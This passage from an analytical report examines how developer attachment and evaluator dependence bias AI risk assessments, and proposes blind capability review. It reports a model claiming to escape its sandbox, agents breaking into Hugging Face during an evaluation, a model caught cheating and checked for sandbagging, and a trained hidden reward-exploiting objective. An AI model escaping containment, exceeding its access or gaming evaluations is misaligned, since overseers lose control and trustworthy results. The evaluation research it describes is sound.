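In the private version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall," Brinsa reports. It also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which had calculated 1.97 from one indicator, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

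A figure of 1.97 is less than two, so neither description is false. But if the estimate had a standard error of 0.3 and the uncertainty followed a bell curve, the chance that the true figure was at least two would be about 46%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but a reader who saw only "not yet" would probably have assumed a much smaller chance.

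METR also rated the risk of catastrophe as low, so it disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the early-warning threshold. METR had the benefit of hindsight, because it examined Anthropic's data until late October and could see how quickly the company kept improving after July. Even so, METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic later withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together.

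### Other developers

There is less evidence about other companies. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it, and marks both as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance that Google would report crossing a threshold by late 2027 at roughly 30%, though what Google reports may differ from what its models can do.

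The outside evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and worried that the scores might be misleading, for example because the model was deliberately underperforming. An AI system that read GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely, though it also caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI then answered a checklist of questions about the model, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in the results.

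Comparing companies properly requires asking each of them the same questions at the same time. METR tried this in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside AI companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Outsiders choose the questions in a pilot like this, whereas a reviewer of a company's own report starts from the company's argument. The pilot could therefore help separate differences between companies from differences in how they write their reports.

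### When the developer is more worried

Some developers have been more alarmed by their own systems than one would expect if fondness made them complacent. OpenAI's early announcement about Astra is one example. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model was too dangerous to release. Kai Williams, in an article reposted by Fred Talks (2026), writes that the safety researcher Sam Bowman was eating a sandwich in a park when he got an email from the model saying it had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Such an experience could inspire awe or fear, but it is also good evidence that the model was dangerous, so alarm would have been reasonable.

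Neither decision shows whether the developer or an outsider judged the danger more accurately. Estimates of how much AI had sped up AI research allow a better comparison, because METR later investigated the question. Mowshowitz notes that in late September, Anthropic estimated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had made this research at least 1.5 times as fast. That was closer to METR's eventual estimate of about twice as fast than Ryan Greenblatt's forecast or the METR team's own expectations were.

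Anthropic had more information than the outsiders because only it could see its unreleased models. The estimates may also refer to slightly different things, such as the speed of research and the speed of overall progress.

### What explains the differences

In the February case, the survey's design explains the reassuring result better than enthusiasm for the model does. The question was about what Opus 4.6 could do, so amazed employees should have overrated it, implying more danger. Five people did give higher answers, perhaps because they were impressed or had misread the question. Anthropic questioned only those five again, which lowered the final count. The survey's wording and its lowest answer also made a reassuring result more likely, whatever the employees felt.

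Liking the model could have affected how people wrote and interpreted the survey. They might have accepted weak evidence more readily because they could not picture Opus 4.6 as a threat. But someone who had no feelings about the model and wanted to finish the assessment could have made the same choices. Under the terms of its own report, Anthropic would have had to write more comprehensive risk reports if it had become less confident that the model could not automate research.

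The company's incentives were more mixed by November. It was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress makes an AI company look valuable. But Chan and Huamani report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. Saying that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold serves all of these purposes, so the statement is weak evidence of what the staff believed or felt.

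Nobody measured awe, excitement or attachment in any of these cases. Most of the comparisons also involve one company, Anthropic, partly because it has published so much. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but would not have expected the company to disclose them all. Outsiders can find fault with a 186-page report far more easily than with a model card line that reads "not reached," so the number of known errors at each company is not a reliable measure of whose judgment is most biased.

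## What independent evaluators can and cannot correct

An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or reviews the developer's assessment. Its staff didn't build the model, haven't spent years on it and shouldn't gain anything from its release. This removes several biases that could affect a developer. But outsiders can still admire the model or be friends with its makers, and they usually need the company's permission to examine it.

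### Which biases remain

Independent evaluators should mostly avoid the IKEA effect, in which people overvalue what they made themselves, because they didn't build the system. They also have no past spending on it to justify, so sunk costs shouldn't affect them. A financial stake is easy to prohibit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

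Liking for a model is harder to remove. METR uses the free model access it gets from AI companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so its staff can find a model useful every day, just as its developers do. If liking a useful technology makes people judge it safer, being independent doesn't protect METR's staff from that bias. The Canadian analysts who graded other people's inventions had no attachment to them but were still too hopeful. Awe might even be greater among outsiders, because they haven't watched the model improve from week to week.

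Evaluators may also have biases that make them overestimate risk. People who choose to study AI's dangers were probably worried about them already, and an organization that found every model harmless might struggle to persuade donors that its work was necessary. Evaluators can grow attached to tests they designed, for the same reasons that developers grow attached to models.

In the earlier example of danger scores, a developer who scored every model 0.5 too low missed 31% of dangerous models instead of 16%. Suppose that 0.3 of that error came from having built the models and wanting to release them, and 0.2 came from admiring them. An outsider who admired the models just as much would still miss about 21%. Averaging the scores of ten more admirers would cancel random errors but not the error they all share. Comparing the developer's scores with the outsiders' would reveal a difference of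 only 0.3, understating the developer's bias.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits to the state regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for 233 plants, randomly chosen from 473, while the rest continued as before.

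The new system differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians measured pollution again at a random sample of plants, to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, cut it the most.

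Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. It does suggest that the auditors' incentives mattered more than their skill. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. They knew how to measure pollution, so better training would not have solved the problem.

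The auditors in the Gujarat trial had a financial reason to mislead the regulator, and there is no sign that they admired the factories. The trial therefore shows how to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they judge, but not how to make them less impressed by a product. It also checked the auditors' reports against a second measurement. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that way, but a second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests or reread the transcripts behind its conclusions.

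### Drug companies and their trials

Research on medicine suggests that a sponsor can influence results even when the researchers follow good methods. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. The difference for side effects, which are closer to the risks of AI, was too uncertain to interpret. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favorable results on harm, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93.

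On the usual measures of quality, the sponsored studies were about as good as the others, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. If their results are biased, the bias must therefore come from something those measures don't cover. Sponsors might compare a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, for example, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. It is also possible that the results are not biased and sponsors are good at choosing drugs that work. The review compared existing studies and did not assign sponsors at random, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat trial.

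An AI company could influence what an honest evaluator reports by deciding what to ask. Suppose a company worries about how its agents behave inside its own offices but asks an outsider to test only how the public version answers dangerous questions. Even if the outsider did excellent work, the published report would make the company look safer than it is.

### The agreements of late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, points out that a model can cause harm inside the company long before the public can use it. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testing the model alone can't reveal. In July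 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo thinks tests shortly before release couldn't have caught the underlying problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the two companies then tried to keep significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

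Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may disclose that Anthropic had information removed and whether its findings depended on that information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

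On November 16, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will investigate whether models secretly try to undermine the company's controls. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and then plans to test the company's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and other bad behavior. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

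| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of Transluce's team |
| Who pays | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI, which covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Who can redact | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who can end the arrangement | Anthropic can withdraw access | Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and OpenAI must agree to any further access |

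Neither company uses random assignment or a central fund, so these arrangements lack two of the main features of the Gujarat reform. METR and Transluce avoid the most direct problem by refusing payment. But access could influence evaluators much as fees influenced the auditors. Evaluators need access for their most important work, and they may hesitate to write something that would make the company less willing to invite them back. No study has measured whether this happens.

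Evaluators don't always need a company's permission to test its model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, done without either company's cooperation. METR could do this because anyone could download the models, but it couldn't have looked inside the companies or tested a model they had not released.

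Outside audits may soon become more common. Anthropic joined other companies in pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September.

A company that hires its own auditor chooses and pays that auditor, as the plants in Gujarat originally did. Each contract would presumably determine the right to redact, unless the government sets common rules. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could end the arrangement without breaking a law that requires audits. The accord could therefore produce many more audits without making the auditors more independent.

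### What the assessors can see and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually specific about the limits on its work. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about any such model. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will disclose what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

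Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI and plans to publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its conditions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't request removals merely because a finding looks bad. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

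Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo Research that the team turned off a safety monitor for a week because it was slowing down an exciting experiment. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. That right lets readers know that something is missing, though they may not be able to tell how serious it is.

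Test results can show what a model does, but an outsider who wants to know whether enthusiasm led staff to ignore a worrying result has to talk to them or read what they wrote at the time. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots," but that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

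OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive models and research tools.

Few people claim that the pilots match Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz considers the promise unfulfilled but welcomes the pilots, because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose arrangement looks to him like contract work for OpenAI.

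The restrictions may also prevent a clear answer. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would be better than a falsely reassuring one, but people at the company who already believe the model is safe may see no reason to change their minds.

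### What companies do with the findings

An accurate report reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The Canadian inventors had independent advice, and many ignored it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, looks for public evidence that AI companies respond to outside findings. Stephen Casper and three other researchers at the center collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about the most advanced models.

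Most of the findings did not reveal a serious problem. Casper and colleagues classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and a possible safety hazard under the developers' own published policies. Of these, 179 met the criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

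Casper and colleagues counted a response only if the company described a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly connected it to the outside finding. A general promise to improve safety would not count, nor would a fix the company made without mentioning the evaluator.

The study therefore doesn't show that companies ignored 154 problems. A company may have fixed a problem quietly to avoid telling attackers where the weakness was, found the problem itself and already been working on it, or replaced the model before anyone needed to repair it. The 86% figure would be the same whether companies fixed all 179 problems but publicly credited the evaluators about one time in seven, or fixed 25 and ignored the rest.

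The truth is probably somewhere in between, and we can't narrow it down much from the public record. If outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed a fault, they can't tell whether its staff took the warning seriously or were too fond of the model to believe it. A company could solve much of this problem by answering each serious finding in writing and letting the evaluator check the fix, even if both had to leave out some details.

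Casper and colleagues found some use of the findings in policy in 40 of the 211 cases, but only one involved binding government action. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, they recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problems and checking the repairs. Gujarat already had a regulator that could punish polluters, which helps explain why more truthful audits led to cleaner plants. More truthful AI evaluations might have less effect without a regulator that can act on them.

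### The argument over METR's independence

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic. Gyges thinks METR is too close to the company, has too few people, and depends on Anthropic's permission for any authority it has.

METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges appreciates this candor but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Accounting rules would generally treat an auditor as conflicted if they had lived with or dated someone they were auditing, and Gyges suspects that METR would have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under such rules.

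Friendships with developers could affect even an honest evaluator's judgment of risk. The evaluator may find it hard to believe that thoughtful friends have built something dangerous. Evaluators and developers who share the same training could also overlook the same kind of failure. But AI is changing so fast that many of the people who understand the newest models have worked at AI companies or know people who do. Someone from outside the field would have fewer conflicts of interest but might miss much more.

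METR answers part of this criticism with a policy of avoiding conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold in November, about two months after Gyges wrote. The disagreement is only modest evidence of independence, because the two still agreed about the risk of catastrophe, but it weakens the argument that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic writes.

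The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is misleading in this respect, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. METR can't order Anthropic to delay a model, and Anthropic can end METR's access. METR's influence comes mainly from publicity. If Anthropic removed the evaluators soon after a critical report, people would probably notice, and the company might look worse than if it had accepted the criticism. Publicity protects the evaluators less if the company shows them a little less information each year.

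Researchers could test whether the prospect of future access changes evaluators' judgments. A company would recruit several qualified teams and tell a randomly chosen half that they could apply to evaluate its next model, and the rest that they could not. It would then give all the teams the same evidence. If the teams that could apply gave lower risk estimates, the prospect of future access would be the likely cause. Agreement between the two groups would not show that their judgments were accurate, because all the teams might still be too impressed by the model.

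### Publishing the evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that better access doesn't guarantee useful results. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. If an evaluator spent six months inside a company and reported only that everything seemed fine, outsiders would have little reason to change their minds.

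In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators, including Cotra's employer METR, should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, testing many hypotheses and showing readers how they reached their conclusions.

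Publication would let companies learn from one another's safety work, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private. It would also let scientists outside the industry form their own opinions. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they stand to gain much less from rapid progress than AI companies' employees do. Finally, readers could judge the evaluators. A company would find it harder to benefit from a friendly evaluator if everyone could see that the evidence didn't support a favorable conclusion.

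This proposal could correct biases that remain even when evaluators are independent. Evaluators may admire a model too much, or trust its developers too much because they are friends. Skeptical readers who haven't spent months with the model or met its developers can look at the same results and check the evaluators' reasoning. Cotra hopes that readers won't have to trust an evaluator's judgment on difficult questions, although they will generally have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying.

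But companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Details of a dangerous ability could help criminals, and details of training could help competitors build more capable models sooner. Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't possible. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

Readers can check much more of some assessments than others. METR stated that the four companies in its early 2026 pilot had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report. The November study of Anthropic, by contrast, had to leave out most of the key evidence. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

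A second group of reviewers could see some of the missing evidence under a confidentiality agreement. They would write their conclusions before seeing METR's, and METR would publish both. This would be the closest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and it would work best if someone other than Anthropic or METR chose the reviewers.

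## How blind capability review would work

An independent evaluator who has heard for months that a model is astonishing may be as impressed by it as its developers are. Blind review deals with this by having reviewers judge a model's work without knowing whose model produced it or which result anyone hopes for.

### What to hide

| What the company hides | Bias this could reduce |
|---|---|
| The model's name and maker | The IKEA effect, loyalty to an employer, dislike of a rival |
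| Whether the model is new | Excitement about a launch, and the assumption that newer means better |
| Whether a person or a model did the work | Awe at seeing a machine do it |
| The result the company hopes for | Reaching the conclusion one wants |
| The threshold at stake | Nudging a borderline estimate to one side |
| Other reviewers' answers | Following the majority or the boss |

Blind review can't stop a reviewer from being impressed by the work itself, which may be something as awe-inspiring as a brilliant proof. A reviewer who is fond of AI in general may also go easy on every model. The company can detect this leniency by including some work whose quality it already knows.

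Blinding is most practical for the people who read the test results and estimate what the model can do. The testers who write the model's instructions can't be blind because they need to know a lot about it, and neither can the executives who decide on its release, because they have to know what they are releasing.

### The medical evidence

Medical researchers have studied blinding more than anyone else. In many trials, an assessor judges whether each patient got better, and may or may not know who received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same outcome. It compares their judgments using odds ratios. Here, an odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a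 lower ratio makes the treatment look better.

The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% lower on average. Suppose half of untreated patients fail to recover, and blinded assessors find that 44% of treated patients fail to recover. A typical unblinded assessor would report about 33% for the treated patients.

This large difference came from a few judgments. The two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients, but also 18% fewer among the others, so they seem to have been more hopeful about all patients, especially those who got the new treatment. The bias wasn't clearly larger when the assessor was more involved in the trial, which is some evidence against attachment as the cause, but 21 trials are too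 few to rule it out.

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), a larger study known as MetaBLIND, examined 1,153 trials. For outcomes that depended on an assessor's judgment, it compared 397 trials, about half of which had blinded their assessors. Trials with and without blinded assessors had almost identical results on average, and the difference didn't clearly grow with the subjectivity of the outcome.

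Two later reviews combined the earlier research. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) covered 47 studies, and *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) covered 41. In the table, a ratio of 1 means blinding assessors made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means unblinded assessors made treatments look better.

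| Study | What it compared | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Two kinds of assessor in the same 21 trials | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | 397 different trials | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Two kinds of assessor in the same 83 trials | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Pitre and colleagues | 1,579 different trials | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
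| Wang and colleagues | Earlier studies of subjective outcomes | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.93 |

The conflict between the first two rows probably has several causes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial, where the patients and treatment were the same, so little except the blinding could explain a disagreement. MetaBLIND compared trials that could differ in many other ways. For example, trials run under ordinary clinical conditions may be less likely to use blinding and tend to find smaller benefits, which would hide the effect of unblinded assessors. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, one at a time, and the result barely changed. But they may also have misclassified some trials whose reports were unclear, and some supposedly blinded assessors may have guessed which patients got which treatment.

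The 21 trials were unusual. Most tested surgery or another procedure, and most of their outcomes were very subjective, such as whether a wound had healed. The ratios for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so unblinded assessors sometimes made the treatment look worse, perhaps because they were trying too hard to be fair.

The two results' intervals also overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so both are compatible with an average exaggeration of 4% to 14%. The later reviews mostly support a real effect, but they share many studies, so they aren't independent confirmations. The comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing about a treatment can change an assessor's judgment, though the size of the effect in a typical trial is still uncertain.

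A study of side effects is closer to the question of AI risk. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that the odds ratios for harm from medicines were 32% lower on average in trials that did not blind participants. Unblinded trials therefore seem to make medicines look safer, as well as more effective. However, the study also compared different trials, and it looked at blinding patients rather than assessors.

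### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists often use blind analysis, in which the people analyzing the data can't see how their choices affect the result. Analysts have to make many choices, such as which measurements to discard, and if they could see the effect of each one, they might keep adjusting until they liked the answer. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces the practice in particle physics to Luis Alvarez, who noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks had made several corrections to its data and chosen which runs to count. Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks. The claim may have depended on those choices, though the group could have stopped publishing for other reasons.

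MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis. In an interview with Stanford University (2015), MacCoun explained that a computer holds the true results but shows them with added noise, a constant error or scrambled labels. The researchers complete their analysis before seeing the true results. They can do further analysis afterward, but they have to label it "post-blind" so readers know to trust it less.

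One way to blind a review of whether AI has doubled a company's pace of progress is to hide the true estimate from the analyst. Physicists sometimes do this by having their software add a secret fixed number to the answer until they finish the analysis, as *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes. Suppose the true estimate of the company's acceleration is 1.97 and the software adds 0.44, so the analyst sees 2.41. Including a disputed benchmark would raise the displayed figure to 2.51. The analyst can tell that including it adds 0.1, but not that it would raise the true estimate above two.

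The method works only if the team agrees beforehand to accept whatever the analysis shows. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* mentions an unwritten exception that lets people change something after unblinding if they would look stupid not to. Its example is a dark matter search in which every candidate turned up at midnight on the first weekend of the month. An AI company would need a similar exception for obvious errors, and should publish the results from before and after the correction.

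Physicists also add fake signals to real data, a technique called salting. In one search for dark matter, analysts knew that some events were artificial but not how many. There were 393, according to *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018).

Fake signals can also test the reviewers. The teams running the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors have arranged for simulated signals to be inserted without the analysts knowing when. In an early exercise, the signal fell in a period of strong ground vibration, and a routine filter removed it from the main list of events. The organizers then revealed the details too soon, before the analysts had checked the events the filter had rejected, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010). *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary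 Coalescence* (2011) reports that in a later run, the analysts correctly identified the planted signal as a strong candidate.

In a safety review, a company could mix the model's work with work by a real expert, at finding software flaws for example, without telling the reviewers whose work is whose. If the reviewers also rated the expert's work as harmless, their low risk rating of the model would not be reassuring.

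### Staged disclosure in forensic science

Forensic examiners often need background information, so hiding all of it would make their work worse. Some researchers instead recommend controlling the order in which examiners receive it. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, explains that a fingerprint examiner should study and describe the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. Otherwise the examiner may start finding the suspect's features in a smudge. Dror reports that examiners who only need to compare two prints learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time. Dror thinks experience and willpower don't protect examiners from bias, and that trying to be unbiased can backfire.

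*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* shows that irrelevant information can bias how people compare faces. Participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches and were told that one of them had committed similar crimes. They judged that person to look more like the criminal, although the researchers had assigned the information to a face at random.

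Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded is the formal version of staged disclosure. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes it as giving experts only the information relevant to their task. They see the actual evidence first, then the other information in order, starting with the most objective, most relevant and least biasing. A capability reviewer could read a model's work and write down an estimate, then learn how the testers had elicited that work and revise the estimate, and only then learn which model produced it. Anyone checking the review could see which information had changed the reviewer's mind.

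Forensic scientists have also proposed an equivalent of a police lineup. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes this filler-control method, in which the examiner compares the crime-scene sample with the suspect's sample and at least one other that definitely doesn't match. An examiner who expects a match can then choose a sample known not to match, which exposes the error.

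The Houston Forensic Science Center goes further and hides entire fake cases among its examiners' real ones. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report on 51 of these cases in *Blind testing in firearms*. In each, examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. But they answered "inconclusive" 74% of the time when the items came from different guns, compared with 31% when the items came from the same gun. Many of the comparisons were deliberately hard, and the laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as a valid answer. An AI company still has to decide beforehand what "inconclusive" means, because it could easily count that answer as "not dangerous."

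### The closest practices in AI

Millions of people have taken part in blind comparisons of AI models. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user enters a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that rankings like this measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well a model does long and consequential work. Even when the models are anonymous, voters can be charmed by answers they can't check.

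Companies can also influence the ranking while every voter stays blind. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers had privately tested many versions of a model and could withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. A company that wanted a reassuring safety review could instead submit several versions and report the weakest. The company should therefore have to name the version under review before anyone sees the results.

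Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and that even a little extra data could improve a model's results on a related test by up to 112%. Developers can therefore train a model to suit judges' tastes even when the judges don't know its name.

Anthropic tried a different kind of blinding in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score answers during training. For instance, it had learned that those systems gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its inner workings and training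 data.

The exercise showed that people can discover a problem in a model without being told what to look for. But the teams knew there was something to find, so the exercise couldn't show how often they would raise a false alarm about a harmless model. To measure that, the organizers would have to mix in models with no hidden objective and tell the teams that some models might not have one.

No developer appears to have published a threshold decision based on the estimates of people who didn't know which model they were judging. The title of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees named both the model and the safeguard level at stake. A company could have run a blind review privately, but it would have had good reason to mention this in its risk report.

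### A protocol

Nobody has tested a full procedure for blind capability review, but the practices above suggest one:

1. The company writes down the question, the threshold, the exact version of the model and the rule for turning estimates into a decision. It gives a copy to an outside evaluator.
2. A coordinator who won't be a reviewer gives the same tasks to the new model, older models and people. The time, tools and number of attempts for each are fixed in advance.
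3. The coordinator removes names and dates, puts all the work into one format and shuffles it.
4. Each reviewer works alone and gives a probability from 0% to 100%. Reviewers then learn how the testers elicited the work and can give a second figure, but the first one stays on the record.
5. If any answers are unclear, the coordinator asks every reviewer the same follow-up questions, or asks nobody.
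6. Reviewers guess which work came from the new model. The coordinator locks the answers, reveals the names and applies the rule.

The rule in the first step should depend on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous ability than to raise a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, *M* how bad it is to treat the model as safe when it has, and *F* how bad it is to add safeguards when it hasn't. Adding safeguards is better when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is larger than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should add safeguards at any probability above 10%.

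People will disagree about the harms, and an enthusiastic executive may consider a delay much more harmful than a cautious executive would. But if they settle this disagreement before seeing any results, they can't choose a rule to suit the new model.

### The staff survey, done blind

A blind version of Anthropic's survey could ask the same number of people the same question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher if it had slightly better tools.

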